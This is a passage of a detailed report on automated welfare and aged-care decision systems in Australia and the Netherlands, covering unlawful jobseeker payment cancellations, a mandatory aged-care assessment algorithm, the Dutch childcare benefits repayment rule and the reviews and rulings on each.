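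If DEWR's staff had had a register of which rules depended on which sections, they could have looked up section 42AF(2) in 2022 and found the rules they needed to change. Deloitte went further and concluded that the business rules did not accurately represent the statute or government policy. It warned that current practices "risk generating ultra vires outcomes", meaning decisions outside the agencies' legal powers.

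Deloitte also found no sign that the software had ever allowed for discretion, or that anyone had turned such a function off. Before April 2022, this was not a fault for third failures in the Penalty Zone, because the law gave officials no discretion over whether to cancel. To judge from the missing function whether a decision was unlawful, the reader therefore also needs to know what the section required that day.

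The code was in poor condition, and programmers could not safely change it. They had often inserted fixes directly instead of changing the rules in the part of the system designed to hold them. This had left thousands of lines of duplicated, conflicting or needlessly complicated code, and any change required manual work across several databases. When DEWR corrected one set of errors in 2023, it introduced another that wrongly penalised 73 people. Deloitte still described the system as "functionally stable in executing programmed logic", meaning that it generally did what it was programmed to do.

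DEWR had described three incidents, affecting at least 1,326 people, as "IT defects". Deloitte disagreed about two of them, finding that the code had worked as its designers intended but that they had translated the policy badly in 2018. It pointed out that the problem in these two cases was the rules the software followed, not its technical stability.

In April 2020, DEWR staff noticed one of the errors, which kept people in the Penalty Zone too long, but DEWR did not release a fix until August 2023. Brookes reported in *Compliance tech automated unlawful payment cancellations* that DEWR had repaid more than $1.2 million to 1,280 people because of such defects.

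Deloitte's main conclusion was that "assurance cannot be provided" about the software's decisions, the business rules or DEWR's governance. This means Deloitte could not vouch for them, which is different from finding the decisions unlawful. An agency could respond to that conclusion by improving its documents, but Anderson's finding meant the agency also had to deal with 964 people whose payments it had no right to cancel in the way it did.

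### Errors in the commissioned review

Deloitte's final report, dated 4 July 2025, contained wrong citations. In September DEWR (2025) warned the firm that these errors "risk undermining the substance and credibility" of its analysis and recommendations. Deloitte corrected both documents on 26 September. It maintained in the new version of the statement that the changes did not affect its findings. DEWR published another corrected version of the final report in February 2026.

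Deloitte chief executive Joanne Gorton admitted in a letter of 14 October (*Apology*, 2025) that staff had not followed "appropriate review and oversight processes". The admission was awkward because Deloitte had just criticised DEWR's quality assurance. According to a news report reposted by the blog Media Dragon (2025), Deloitte did not at first tell DEWR that it had used AI.

A wrong academic reference doesn't change what is in DEWR's code, but the public references were among the few things outsiders could check. Most of Deloitte's evidence about the system consisted of interviews and documents that the firm cited by code numbers and kept on file. The June statement also contains an arithmetical mistake. Deloitte says that 194,670 people had their payments suspended in one quarter and gives the monthly average as 48,667, which is the quarterly figure divided by four. Dividing by three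 gives 64,890.

In August, Anderson had cited Deloitte's review as support for his own findings. His comments on the software's instability depend on that review, but his conclusion about section 42AF(2) doesn't, because anyone can read the section and the agencies described their own process to him. DEWR at least published the review, including its criticisms, whereas Human Services never received a finished version of PwC's report on Robodebt.

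### What each standard could reveal

DEWR's lawyers had identified the problem with section 42AF(2) before either review began, so the reviews can't show which reviewer would have found it first. But the reviewers' checks would probably have revealed different things about it.

| Check | Review standard | What it could reveal about cancellations after a third failure |
|---|---|---|
| DEWR's software tests | Business rules | Nothing, because the software followed the rules |
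| Services Australia's quality checks | Legislation and policy, as the agency understood them | Probably nothing |
| Deloitte's review | Policy, business rules and their links to the statute | No provision for discretion, and a risk of unlawful decisions |
| Ombudsman's investigation | Section 42AF(2) | Every cancellation was unlawful |

Deloitte reviewed the whole system but could not settle legal questions. It also found practical problems that Anderson would not have found by reading the Act, such as code that programmers could not safely change. Anderson reached a firm legal conclusion, but only about the provision he had chosen to investigate.

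That choice may have left out most of the people affected. Economic Justice Australia, an advocacy group that represents community legal centres, estimates that the government illegally cancelled the payments of about 310,000 people. Anderson did not test this estimate, but the concerns about section 42AM that he mentioned in his next report involve cancellations on that scale, which he left outside his main investigation. The figure of 964 therefore covers only the people affected by one error, and the system may have treated others unlawfully.

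### Fairness, providers and compensation

In December 2025 Anderson published a second report, the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025). It covered the same 964 people and their 985 cancellations, but this time he asked whether the agencies had been fair and reasonable. First Nations people made up 46% of the group, compared with an average of 16% of people using Workforce Australia Services, the provider-run part of the national employment service. About a quarter of the group had a recorded vulnerability, such as mental illness or homelessness.

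DEWR had decided to compensate only people who would have kept their payment if an official had used the discretion lawfully. The argument for this is that the compensation scheme requires evidence of actual loss, and someone whose payment an official would have cancelled anyway is arguably no worse off. Anderson objected that these people had still lost their income through an unlawful decision, with immediate consequences. DEWR was also guessing what an official would have decided up to three years earlier, under a section that set no criteria for the choice.

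By 1 December DEWR had recommended compensation in 651 cases, about two-thirds of the total. The 604 people already paid had received an average of $1,445, roughly four weeks of JobSeeker at the lower rate. If DEWR applied its own test when making these recommendations, it thought officials would have spared most of the people affected. That is hard to reconcile with its earlier belief that changing "must" to "may" would make no practical difference, although reviewers in 2025 may have been more generous than officials would have been in 2022.

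Anderson thought the process put too much work on the people affected. DEWR's first letter didn't tell them when it had cancelled their payment or why, yet people who disputed a refusal had to find old information to support their case. Anyone with further losses, such as the cost of borrowing money, had to make a separate claim. Anderson recommended that DEWR invite people to describe all their losses, and help them do so, before it decided on compensation.

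He also found that the agencies had been slow to explain the pause. In February 2025, seven months after the pause began, Services Australia was still warning at least one jobseeker that another failure could lead to cancellation.

Much of the report concerned the providers, whose decisions begin the penalty process for most people. They gave Services Australia too little information about jobseekers for its assessments and investigations, and other officials overturned many of their decisions. When DEWR lacked the data to judge a provider on some criterion, it could still rate the provider "moderate". The software also suspended payments automatically when someone in the Penalty Zone failed a task, which made the penalty harder to challenge. Anderson suggested giving people five days to respond before a suspension.

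Checking the final decision against section 42AF(2) would miss many of these problems. An official could weigh all the circumstances on file and lawfully cancel a payment even though the provider had left out the most important one.

### What has happened since

DEWR confirmed in its *Secretary's statement in response to Ombudsman’s report* (2025) that it accepted the recommendations directed to it. The government also committed $44 million to correcting known problems and employing human decision-makers, according to The Point's *Welfare advocates criticise federal government response to report* (2026).

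In June 2026 the new secretary, Simon Duggan, told a Senate committee that the discretionary decisions would take longer to restore because they needed larger changes to software, procedures and training, Shepparton News reported. In August Duggan announced in *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration* that section 42AF(2) would stay paused, probably until the first quarter of 2027. By August DEWR had also agreed with Services Australia on their roles when the government drafts legislation, and had been mapping and testing processes that could affect someone's payment.

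On 26 October 2026, DEWR resumed cancellations under section 42AM and suspensions for people who refuse work. Duggan had made this conditional on assurance work and system tests, but his August statement did not mention an outside check. Five advocacy groups, including ACOSS and Economic Justice Australia, objected in a joint statement, *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations* (The Antipoverty Centre, 2026). They argued that DEWR had not shown how its processes would prevent unlawful decisions. They also pointed out that the government had cancelled more than 80,000 payments under these rules in one year before the pause. That is far more than the 985 cancellations Anderson examined.

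The pauses never covered all suspensions. ACOSS (2025) counted a million of them in the year before the December report.

In October 2026 DEWR began using its records to identify people likely to be eligible for compensation and inviting them to claim. People can now also claim for non-financial harm, as Anderson recommended, though they still have to apply. DEWR consulted the public on a draft Digital Protections Framework in September and was still considering the responses when it restarted the cancellations, four and a half years after Parliament required the safeguard.

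## Aged-care assessments: an algorithm that assessors may not override

Since 1 November 2025, an algorithm has decided how much home support the Australian government will fund for an older person. A trained assessor interviews the person and enters the answers, but has to accept the result. The department responsible says the law gives assessors no discretion to change it. On that reading, an assessor who substituted her own judgement would be acting unlawfully. This differs from the jobseeker cases, where Parliament had given officials a discretion but the software did not allow for it.

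In October 2026 the Commonwealth Ombudsman found that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing had administered this system unreasonably. The investigation did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct or establish how often they were wrong.

### From an interview to a funding level

In 2021 a royal commission on aged care recommended that the government replace its home-care programs with a new one and merge two assessment services. For the merged service, the department developed the Integrated Assessment Tool, a digital questionnaire about a person's health, abilities and circumstances. It includes 11 clinically validated measures that assessors use when relevant.

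The assessors work for organisations under contract to the department. The Australian National Audit Office's *Aged care single assessment system* puts the contracts at $1.5 billion over five years. About 113,150 people were waiting for an assessment in October 2025, and the average wait was 53.5 days, not counting assessments in hospital.

Two algorithms use the answers. The classification algorithm assigns people to one of eight levels of ongoing home support, according to The Medical Republic's *DoHDA nitpicks ‘AI’ v ‘algorithm’ rather than answer the question*. The level determines the funding. The algorithm can also direct someone to an older program, the Commonwealth Home Support Program, or find them ineligible for ongoing help. The other algorithm assigns a priority category, which affects how long the person waits for a place, so a wrong category can delay support even when the level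 is right.

Internal papers in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *FOI 26-2690 documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026) describe three layers in the classification algorithm:

- what the person can and cannot do
- how well the help they already have meets their needs
- "compounding factors", which make their care more complex than that of other people with similar abilities and help.

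In an October 2025 email, an official explained that the government's published rules set out the first two layers but not the regression equations in the third. A regression equation estimates something, such as how much care a person needs, by giving each characteristic a weight calculated from past cases. Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care* reports that the department insists the tool is a rules-based algorithm, not machine learning. Even so, nobody could work out those weights by reading the Act.

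### Why the assessor has to accept the result

Under section 78 of the Aged Care Act 2024, an official called an assessment delegate decides the person's level after the assessor has finished. The delegate must follow the criteria, methods or procedures in the rules made under the Act. According to the contents list in the Federal Register of Legislation's *Aged Care Rules 2025* (2025), section 81-10 covers the levels for ongoing home support and section 87-5 covers the priority categories. The government has written much of the algorithm into these rules, which are legislation. The business rules at Centrelink and DEWR were the agencies' own documents, and the statute prevailed over them.

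The department told assessment organisations that the criteria in section 81-10 are "prescriptive" and do not allow a different level of ongoing home support. An assessor can override the algorithm only to recommend another kind of help, such as end-of-life care, a short restorative program or a place in a residential home, and cannot move someone from Level 3 to Level 4. In its answers to expected questions, the department made no exception for hardship and expressly ruled one out for First Nations people.

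The override button is still in the software, and anyone who uses it has to give a reason. The department planned to monitor its use and raise improper overrides with the contractors.

The government decided before the 2024–25 budget to remove the override, a Senate inquiry heard (*What are human assessors good for*, The Medical Republic). Assessors found out much later. The department issued the revised manual on 31 October 2025, the day before the new system began, and described the change as a clarification. HelloCare (2026) reported that assessors had expected to use their clinical judgement. Lynda Henderson, who served on the working group that helped design the tool, called the result a fundamental betrayal of the group's intentions.

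The department said the update was based on "clear legal guidance". It blacked out several pages of the October emails as legally privileged, so outsiders can't check that guidance.

### A lawful result that is clinically wrong

An invented scheme, much simpler than the real one, shows the problem. It gives points for difficulty with everyday tasks, subtracts points for help the person already gets, and adds points for compounding factors. A total of 20 to 29 means Level 3, 30 to 39 means Level 4, and 40 to 49 means Level 5.

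An assessor visits a man with motor neurone disease, which gradually paralyses the muscles. She records that his wife helps him wash and dress every day. In fact his wife works and can help only on some mornings, so the assessor later corrects the answer.

| Part of the score | First version | After the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty with everyday tasks | 36 | 36 |
| Help he already gets | −14 | −8 |
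| Compounding factors | +6 | +6 |
| Total | 28 | 34 |
| Result | Level 3 | Level 4 |

The assessor is a physiotherapist who has seen many people with this disease. She expects that within three months he will need two people to lift him, and she would put him at Level 5. But the scheme has no question about how fast a condition is getting worse, so no truthful set of answers will produce Level 5.

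The software converts 34 points to Level 4, as the business rules require, so it passes a conformity check. The law also puts 34 points at Level 4, so the decision passes a lawfulness check. An independent recalculation gives Level 4 too, because it applies the same law. If the physiotherapist is right, the man gets too little care even though the decision passes all three checks.

Aged Care Guide reports that Peter Willcocks, a member of the government's aged-care advisory panel, has compared the tool to Robodebt. The comparison is imperfect, according to Healthed, because an assessor still interviews each person at home. Under Robodebt, the Social Security Act made a person's benefit depend on their fortnightly income, so anyone with the payslips could show that an averaged debt was wrong. The Aged Care Act instead leaves the criteria for each level to the rules, so a person who gets too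 little care can't prove it by comparing the result with the statute.

A lawfulness check could still find faults in the real system. Programmers may have coded section 81-10 wrongly, or the government may have made a rule that the Act does not authorise. If section 78 requires delegates to follow criteria prescribed by the rules, a reviewer should also ask which rule authorises the regression equations, since the rules do not contain them. She would probably start with section 81-7, which defines the home support compounding factors. None of these checks would show whether Level 4 is enough for the man in the example.

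### The complaints and the April 2026 investigation

By April 2026 families, assessors and advocacy groups had made hundreds of complaints about the tool. Some people were assigned less support than they already had. In the petition *End algorithm-only aged care assessments. Let a qualified human decide*, a carer wrote that their partner, who has a brain tumour and needs physiotherapy to keep walking, had been on Level 3 of four under the old program. The algorithm put the partner on Level 3 of eight, which the carer described as "a fraction of the support".

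When the Ombudsman began investigating that month, critics objected that the office would examine the complaints and not the algorithm, a distinction they thought bordered on the absurd, according to HelloCare's *Ombudsman investigating complaints about aged care tool* (2026). Clare Sullivan, who heads a charity for people with motor neurone disease, welcomed the investigation but warned that it could miss the central issue (MND Australia's *Ombudsman probe must go further on Aged Care algorithm* (2026)). A week later, two commissioners described the investigation more broadly, as one into the use of the tool, in the Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026).

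The critics were right to worry, because complaint files can show how the system fails some people but not how often it does so.

### The October 2026 findings

The final report went well beyond individual complaints. According to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), the Ombudsman examined the legal basis of the decisions, what the department had told the public, and how people could challenge a result. But the critics were partly right in their main fear, because the investigation did not test whether the classifications were accurate.

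The Ombudsman found that current law gives assessors no authority to replace the algorithm's decisions, even when they judge an outcome clinically inappropriate. It would therefore have been hard to show that each such outcome was unlawful. But the Ombudsman can also criticise lawful conduct, and found that the department had administered the system unreasonably. A reviewer limited to lawfulness might have had no grounds to criticise the missing override.

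Public information did not adequately explain how an assessor's answers led to a result, and the Ombudsman said the tool would be a "technological black box" unless the department disclosed more. The office also found that the department had not complied with two Robodebt Royal Commission recommendations, one on explaining and publishing automated decision rules and one on independent monitoring.

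In the October 2025 email, an official wrote that the algorithm was "not a black box model" and that independent experts could scrutinise it. Both descriptions can be accurate, because an expert who has the equations can follow each step from answers to result, but the department hadn't published them. On 6 October 2026, less than three weeks before the Ombudsman's report came out, the department published information about the classification algorithm. The Ombudsman welcomed this but said it was not yet clear whether outside experts could use the information to reproduce people's results.

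The Ombudsman's main recommendation was to change the law so that assessment delegates could substitute their own decision when the algorithm's outcome is clinically inappropriate or not in the older person's best interests. The department only "noted" this recommendation and pointed to a narrower process for escalating complex cases.

### What the trials could show

The department defended the algorithm partly by saying that it had run 22,000 live trials of the tool's questions in 2023, and that more than 200,000 assessments completed in 2024–25 had informed changes to the classification algorithm. The Ombudsman replied that the trials and consultations involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation.

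Aged Care Guide reported evidence from a Senate hearing that the government never trialled the algorithm before its rollout. This is compatible with the department's claim about the 2023 trial, which was mainly meant to collect data for refining the classification system. Such data can help statisticians build a formula without showing whether the finished formula gives the right answers. Rintoul, in *Health officials reveal no audit on algorithm which assesses older Aussies*, reports that officials also disclosed that there had been no audit of the algorithm and no consultation on its final version.

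The department hired a consultancy, Taylor Fry, to review the trial data. The firm examined whether the 22,002 assessments were good enough to build a classification system, but did not review the modelling. Its opinion mainly concerned a system that would operate alongside human funding decisions in 2024–25. It thought it prudent for such systems "to operate without direct funding implications for a period" before full implementation. The scope of its review did not include whether the algorithm would perform well enough to replace a human decision-maker.

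Taylor Fry also understood that the department would test the model substantially and use the results to help decide how much responsibility humans kept. But before the 2024–25 budget, the government decided to remove the override. The department had not yet collected any of the 200,000 later assessments, so they can't have been the reason for the decision, though they may have improved the algorithm.

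Taylor Fry also noticed gaps in the data. Assessors had used the depression scale and two incontinence scales with fewer than 3% of participants each, or fewer than about 660 people. Taylor Fry thought this was probably because few participants met the conditions for using them. That explanation is reasonable, but with so few cases, an equation built from these data may be right on average and still be unreliable for people with uncommon problems.

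The department may already have the data for a better test. If humans still made the final decisions in 2024–25, as Taylor Fry expected, its records should contain both those decisions and the answers that the algorithm uses. Running the current algorithm on those answers would show how often its results differ from the human decisions, and for which kinds of people. The comparison would be rough because the old program had four levels and the new one has eight.

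### Reviews and corrections

A person who disagrees with their level can ask the department to reconsider it within 28 days of receiving the notice. Aged Care Guide gives the outcomes of 541 requests for review:

| Outcome | Requests |
|---|---|
| Reviewer confirmed the decision | 92 |
| Reviewer varied the decision or set it aside | 132 |
| Person withdrew the request | 215 |
| Request had no legal standing | 102 |

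Of the 224 decisions that reviewers either confirmed or changed, they changed 59%. This proportion is high, but it isn't the algorithm's error rate, because people who ask for a review are more likely than others to have a wrong result. The 215 withdrawals are also hard to interpret, because some people may have got a new assessment and others may have given up.

A departmental reviewer has to apply the same rules as the original delegate. In the invented example, the reviewer could raise the man from Level 3 to Level 4 after learning that his wife works, but could not raise him to Level 5, even if the physiotherapist was convincing. Many of the 132 changes therefore probably came from new or corrected information about the person.

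The department has blamed wrong results on what assessors enter, according to The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong*. Monique Ryan, an independent member of parliament, replied that this missed the point. The review figures are weak evidence for the department's view, because reviewers can correct the inputs but not the formula. They would find mostly input errors even if the formula were badly wrong.

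In mid-2026 the department began letting assessors edit completed assessments. An expert quoted in The Medical Republic's *IAT ‘fix’ labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing* said this was inefficient and avoided deeper questions about the tool. The change should help assessors correct genuine mistakes like the one about the wife. However, an assessor who has seen the result could also be tempted to adjust her answers until the algorithm gives the level she thinks is right. This would in practice be an override with no recorded reason, and it would corrupt the data the department uses to refine the algorithm.

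### Whether to restore the override

Senator Anne Ruston, the opposition's health and aged care spokesperson, introduced a bill in 2026 to restore the human override. Twenty-one federal politicians from different parties signed an open letter calling for human oversight. The Senate passed the bill, but the government was blocking it in the lower house, according to the carer's petition.

The department argues against a general override on the grounds that funding is limited and a standard method allocates it consistently and equitably. This argument deserves weight because two assessors may judge the same person differently, and people with confident relatives may get more from a sympathetic assessor. An assessor who raises one person's level also doesn't see who waits longer as a result. If overrides increased the average cost of a place by 5%, a fixed budget would pay for nearly 5% fewer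 places.

But a formula can be consistently wrong. If it ignores how quickly a disease is progressing, it will underestimate the needs of everyone whose disease progresses quickly. It is hard to call the saving equitable when it comes from those people.

The Ombudsman's proposal would let only delegates, rather than every assessor, substitute a different level, and only on two grounds. The department could require a written reason for each substitution, as the software already does for permitted overrides, and compare how often different organisations make substitutions. The reasons would also be evidence of where the formula fails. For example, if delegates kept raising the level of people with the same disease, the department would know which part of the formula to examine.

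The government has chosen a narrower remedy, a review route for exceptional circumstances that it expects to begin in January 2027. How much this helps will depend on whether reviewers can depart from the algorithm's result. It will also depend on how rare a case must be to count as exceptional, because a mistake that affects everyone with a particular condition may not qualify.

### Testing whether the results are correct

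The government has also announced an independent review of how the tool sets classifications and priorities. It plans to publish the report and table it in Parliament in the first half of 2027. The national auditor has listed the assessment system as a possible audit topic, with a focus on how the department has implemented and delivered it.

To check whether classifications are correct, the reviewers need a measure of people's needs that does not come from the algorithm. They could randomly select several hundred recently assessed people and have experienced clinicians visit them and recommend a level of support without knowing the algorithm's result. A random sample would include people who got too much support as well as those who got too little.

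At least two clinicians should see each person, because clinicians also disagree with each other. Suppose the algorithm matches the first clinician in 70% of cases. That would look poor if the two clinicians matched each other in 90% of cases, but quite good if they matched in only 72%. The reviewers could also follow people for a year to see whether those whose levels seemed low went into hospital or residential care more often than others with similar needs.

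Reviewers should test the complete tool rather than rely on the reputation of its parts. Aged Care Insite's *New aged care algorithm under investigation by ombudsman* points out that the error rates of the 11 validated measures compound when assessors use them together. For example, if each measure were right 95% of the time and the errors were unrelated, all 11 would be right in only 57% of cases. This example exaggerates the problem, since most people don't need all 11 measures and a small error in one may not change the person's classification. But validating each measure separately doesn't show how accurate the final classification is.

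A fairness standard also raises the question of whether people with equal needs get equal support. When the department ruled out overrides for First Nations people, it advised assessors to consider culturally appropriate measures instead. One of the tool's measures is the Kimberley Indigenous Cognitive Assessment, a test of memory and thinking developed with Aboriginal people. Taylor Fry found that assessors rarely used it in the first half of the 2023 trial, until the department reminded them how important the cognitive tests were. The reviewers in 2027 could check how often assessors use it now, and whether First Nations people get the levels of support that clinicians who know their communities would recommend.

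## Dutch childcare benefits: when the courts accepted the agency's rule

Australia's aged-care assessors had to accept the algorithm's result because the government had written the criteria into legislation. The Dutch tax authority's rule for reclaiming childcare benefits was only its own interpretation of two statutes. But from 2011 the Netherlands' highest general administrative court accepted that interpretation, and for eight years a parent who was slightly short on one payment could lose a whole year's benefit. In October 2019 the court interpreted the same provisions differently and abandoned the rule.

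### How a small shortfall became a large debt

Dutch parents who work or study buy childcare from a registered centre or childminder, and the government reimburses part of the cost, depending on their income. In 2019 it paid more than €3 billion to 656,000 parents, according to *Lessen uit de kinderopvangtoeslagzaken* (2021), a study by the Council of State (Raad van State) of its own judgments on the benefit. The tax authority (Belastingdienst) pays the benefit in advance, based on the parents' own estimate, and at first it checked very little. Parents later had to prove that they had paid the full cost, including the part the benefit didn't cover. This own contribution averaged €1,800 in 2019.

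The Childcare Act did not say what should happen if a parent could prove only some of the payments. The tax authority decided that such a parent was entitled to nothing. Under Article 26 of the General Act on Income-Related Schemes, she then owed the entire amount to be recovered, which was the whole advance.

Suppose a year of childcare costs €10,000, and a mother's income entitles her to 70% of it. She receives €7,000 and must pay the other €3,000 herself, but she misreads the last invoice and pays only €2,500.

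| Step | All-or-nothing reading | Proportional reading |
|---|---|---|
| Costs she can prove she paid | €9,500 | €9,500 |
| Benefit she is entitled to | €0 | €6,650 (70% of €9,500) |
| Advance she received | €7,000 | €7,000 |
| Amount she must repay | €7,000 | €350 |

The authority could reclaim several years at once, so the same mistake in three years would cost her €21,000. Most of the harm came from the authority setting her entitlement at zero. If it had calculated the entitlement proportionally, she would have had to repay only €350, even under a strict reading of article 26.

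In 2009 the State Advocate, the government's lawyer, had advised the authority to set a lower benefit for parents who had not paid their contribution, and then to assess each case individually. The authority developed the strict rule instead, as the Venice Commission's *Opinion on the Legal Protection of Citizens* (2021) recounts. (The Venice Commission is a body of constitutional experts that advises the members of the Council of Europe.)

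The authority argued in court that if it reclaimed only the missing amount, parents would have no financial reason to pay their contribution. This argument has some merit. If the mother had arranged with her childminder to skip the whole €3,000, she would have to repay €2,100 under the proportional reading and would still be €900 better off after being caught. But a fine could remove that gain without taking €7,000 from someone who mistakenly paid €500 too little.

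### What the risk model contributed

The authority's computer system chose many of the applications that officials checked. According to the Venice Commission, the authority introduced a system in 2011 that let it check far more people and used a self-learning model to pick out suspect applications. The model learned from examples of correct and incorrect applications and used citizenship as one of many indicators. In July 2020 the Dutch data protection authority reported that this use of nationality was discriminatory and broke European data protection law. The Netherlands Court of Audit, the national auditor, has since examined other government algorithms.

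The model affected who was checked, and the repayment rule determined how much a parent who failed a check had to repay. Suppose one parent in ten has a small shortfall, whatever their nationality, and the authority checks 5% of Dutch applicants and 20% of foreign ones. It would then reclaim a year's benefit from five in every 1,000 Dutch applicants and 20 in every 1,000 foreign ones. Removing nationality from the model could even out those numbers, but each checked parent with a shortfall like the mother's would still lose €7,000. A proportional rule alone would reduce each loss to €350, but foreign parents would still be four times as likely to suffer one.

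The rule may also have distorted the model. If officials took the model's training examples from past checks, an application from a parent who was €500 short presumably counted as incorrect. Groups that the authority checked more often would then have supplied more of those examples.

The authority came to suspect some families without using the model. In 2013 it set up an anti-fraud team, which investigated whole childcare businesses and assumed that 80% of the parents using them were "bad". One of the team's investigations led to the National Ombudsman's report.

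### The Ombudsman's investigation of 232 families

In February 2016 a lawyer complained to the National Ombudsman, Reinier van Zutphen, that the tax authority was taking far too long to decide her clients' objections. His investigators' report, *Geen powerplay maar fair play* ("No power play but fair play"; van den Berg, Alhadjri and Mulder, 2017), covers the authority's treatment of about 232 families who used the same childminder agency.

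The Ombudsman judges whether an agency has behaved properly, which is a wider question than whether it has obeyed the law. Proper conduct includes fair play, which means an agency must give people a real opportunity to put their case and tell them openly about the procedures they can use. Proper conduct also requires the agency to act promptly.

The authority had visited 20 childminders and inspected the agency's books. It had doubts about their records but had not established that any particular family was ineligible. On 9 July 2014 it decided to end all 232 families' benefits from 1 September, and it asked them for evidence only later that month. The law required it to ask first, then send a reminder, and to end a benefit only after finding that the parent wasn't entitled to it. In the meantime, it could suspend payments if it had a concrete reason for suspicion. The authority said it had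 wanted to stop parents from creating evidence. The investigators replied that people could forge documents at any stage, so this did not justify skipping the steps.

The all-or-nothing rule made the early stop much worse. Without the benefit, many parents couldn't pay for childcare from September, so they had not paid the full costs for the year. The authority then reclaimed what it had paid them from January to August. A new application could have protected the later months, but the computer system rejected any that started on 1 September, because that day was recorded as the end of the old benefit. The authority said it would have accepted one starting on 2 September. It deliberately hadn't told the parents this, because it doubted that their existing claims were valid.

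Parents also had trouble objecting because the authority didn't tell them which documents were missing. They filed 390 objections. The authority missed the legal deadline in 160 of these cases, by an average of 18 months. Of the 344 objections it had decided by November 2016, it upheld 51%.

Van Zutphen concluded that the authority had breached both requirements. He recommended that it follow the statutory procedure, state which evidence was missing, and recheck rejected objections and pending appeals. He also asked it to apologise to the parents and compensate them for their suffering.

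He did not recommend ending the all-or-nothing rule, although his standard would have allowed him to call it unfair. The report explains that parents generally had to pay the costs in full to keep their benefit, and shows how this trapped the 232 families, but he treated the requirement as settled law.

### What the authority did with the recommendations

In the Belastingdienst's *Uw rapport "Geen powerplay maar fair play"* (November 2017), the authority's director-general accepted that it had paid too little attention to the parents' side. He said that in July 2016 it had stopped ending benefits while an investigation was under way, and he promised clearer decisions and a recheck of the old cases.

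He was less forthcoming about apologies and money. The authority would apologise to parents who had suffered from the stop, for example when their objection or appeal succeeded. It would be more flexible about payment deadlines and instalments, but anyone who wanted damages had to file a claim under the ordinary rules. Two months earlier, officials had sent the state secretary for finance a note on the legal consequences of apologising to citizens (Ministerie van Financiën, *Rapport Nationale ombudsman over gastouderopvang de juridische gevolgen van excuses aan burgers*, 2017).

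The director-general also pointed out that about half of the parents still had no entitlement after the recheck. This is weak evidence of abuse, because the authority was still applying the all-or-nothing rule. Nextens, a Dutch tax news service, describes a case from the same group in which the authority refused a whole year's benefit, citing a payment difference of €115. The Venice Commission writes that the investigation eventually found no fraud.

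In April 2018 Van Zutphen wrote to the authority about the apologies and the number of objections and appeals. He received a reply the next month, the Belastingdienst's *Geen powerplay maar fair play* (2018). Nextens reports that he later asked the state secretary, Menno Snel, to find a solution for the families. This was essentially what he had recommended in 2017, but he had no power to order it.

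### How the Council of State upheld the rule

The Council of State has an advisory division, which comments on bills, and a judicial division, which is the highest general administrative court. When the government drafted the General Act, the advisory division warned that a system making decisions on this scale needed a hardship clause, a power to make exceptions when the result would be unfair. Parliament adopted only a narrow one. The judicial division later treated the lack of a general hardship clause as a reason to read the law strictly.

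The first cases about parents who could not account for their benefit reached the judges in 2011 and 2012. Most of these parents had no proof of payment at all, and some childminder agencies had applied in parents' names and misused the money. Requiring full repayment in such cases was reasonable, but the judges accepted a rule that also covered much smaller faults. These cases come from the examples that the Raad van State gives:

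| Judgment | Benefit for the year | Amount not accounted for | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2011 | €60,000 | €58,400 | 97% |
| June 2016 | €16,561 | €3,101 | 19% |
| January 2018 | €17,061 | €190 | 1% |
| October 2019 | €15,937 | €2,174 | 14% |

The faults generally got smaller over time, though not in every case. (In the October 2019 case, the parents could not account for half of the next year's benefit.)

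Judges at the Rotterdam district court disagreed early on. They were already applying a proportional approach and wrote to the Council of State about it. Judges from both courts discussed the letter in February 2014, but the Council of State kept its position. It never replied, and it did not address Rotterdam's arguments in its judgments.

Finance ministry officials had considered a milder policy in late 2012. After the Council of State ruled against a parent that December, they decided to follow the court and not limit repayments to the unpaid contribution. The court had accepted the authority's reading of the law, and the ministry then took the judgment as a reason to keep that reading. Similarly, in the Robodebt case, Social Services cited an Ombudsman's report that relied partly on the department's own assurance. The Dutch officials had a much better excuse, because a court's reading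 of the law binds an agency.

### Why the judges took until 2019

The Council of State explained that it had become trapped by its own rulings. Under the general principle of proportionality in Dutch administrative law, a decision must not harm someone out of proportion to its purpose. But the principle applies only where the statute leaves the agency some choice, and the judges had ruled in 2011 and 2012 that the childcare benefits statute left none. They debated the rule intensively in 2014 and 2016 and kept it both times. Some of those involved later said that colleagues had stressed consistency so strongly that it was hard to raise doubts about unjust results.

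The judges also poorly understood what happened after a judgment. They ruled on benefits and repayments, while civil courts dealt with debt collection. When the judges asked about the consequences for parents, the authority's representatives regularly answered that anyone who had not acted with intent or gross negligence could pay what they could afford for 24 months, and the authority would not collect the rest. But the authority ignored some of the parents' other debts when calculating what they could afford. Its decisions about who had acted with intent or gross negligence were also unreliable. The Venice Commission cites official findings that the authority labelled between 25,000 and 35,000 people as malicious or grossly negligent between 2012 and 2019, and that 94% of these labels were unjustified.

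From 2016 the judges softened the rule slightly, limiting recovery to five years and stopping the authority from reclaiming benefits over rounding differences. In March 2017, five months before the Ombudsman's report, they ruled that the authority had acted unlawfully in stopping the benefit of one of the 232 families. The judges also encouraged settlements, and parties settled about 100 cases from 2015 onwards. The settlements helped those parents but probably delayed a change in the rule. The district courts didn't know about them because nobody recorded them.

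A large benefits fraud came to light in 2013, and many members of parliament complained that enforcement was too lax. In 2014 the lower house rejected a motion to investigate the harshness and scale of the repayments. The judges admitted that this political pressure for strictness had influenced their thinking.

This account comes from the court's investigation of itself, so it may not be fully frank. Outside moderators led the interviews with the judges, but the independent committee that oversaw the work could not tell how far the moderators had followed up on the answers. The committee had asked for an analysis of the court's culture, but wrote that the interviews gave it no clear insight into that culture.

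### The reversal of October 2019

On 23 October 2019 the Council of State gave two judgments. In the first, it held that the authority could set a partial benefit when a parent had paid only part of the costs, and had to apply the principle of proportionality when doing so. In the second, which Drahmann and Jongkind (2020) annotate, it applied the same principle to reclaiming benefits. It also let parents who had already lost under the old rule ask for a new decision.

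In December 2019 the finance minister issued a decree, the *Verzamelbesluit Toeslagen* (Ministerie van Financiën, 2019), setting out how the authority would calculate benefits for partly paid childcare. Parliament added the missing hardship clause in 2020. Even after the reversal, the Council of State ruled in September 2020 that another provision, article 1.6(3) of the Childcare Act, allowed no exceptions to its conditions (Drahmann and Jongkind, 2021).

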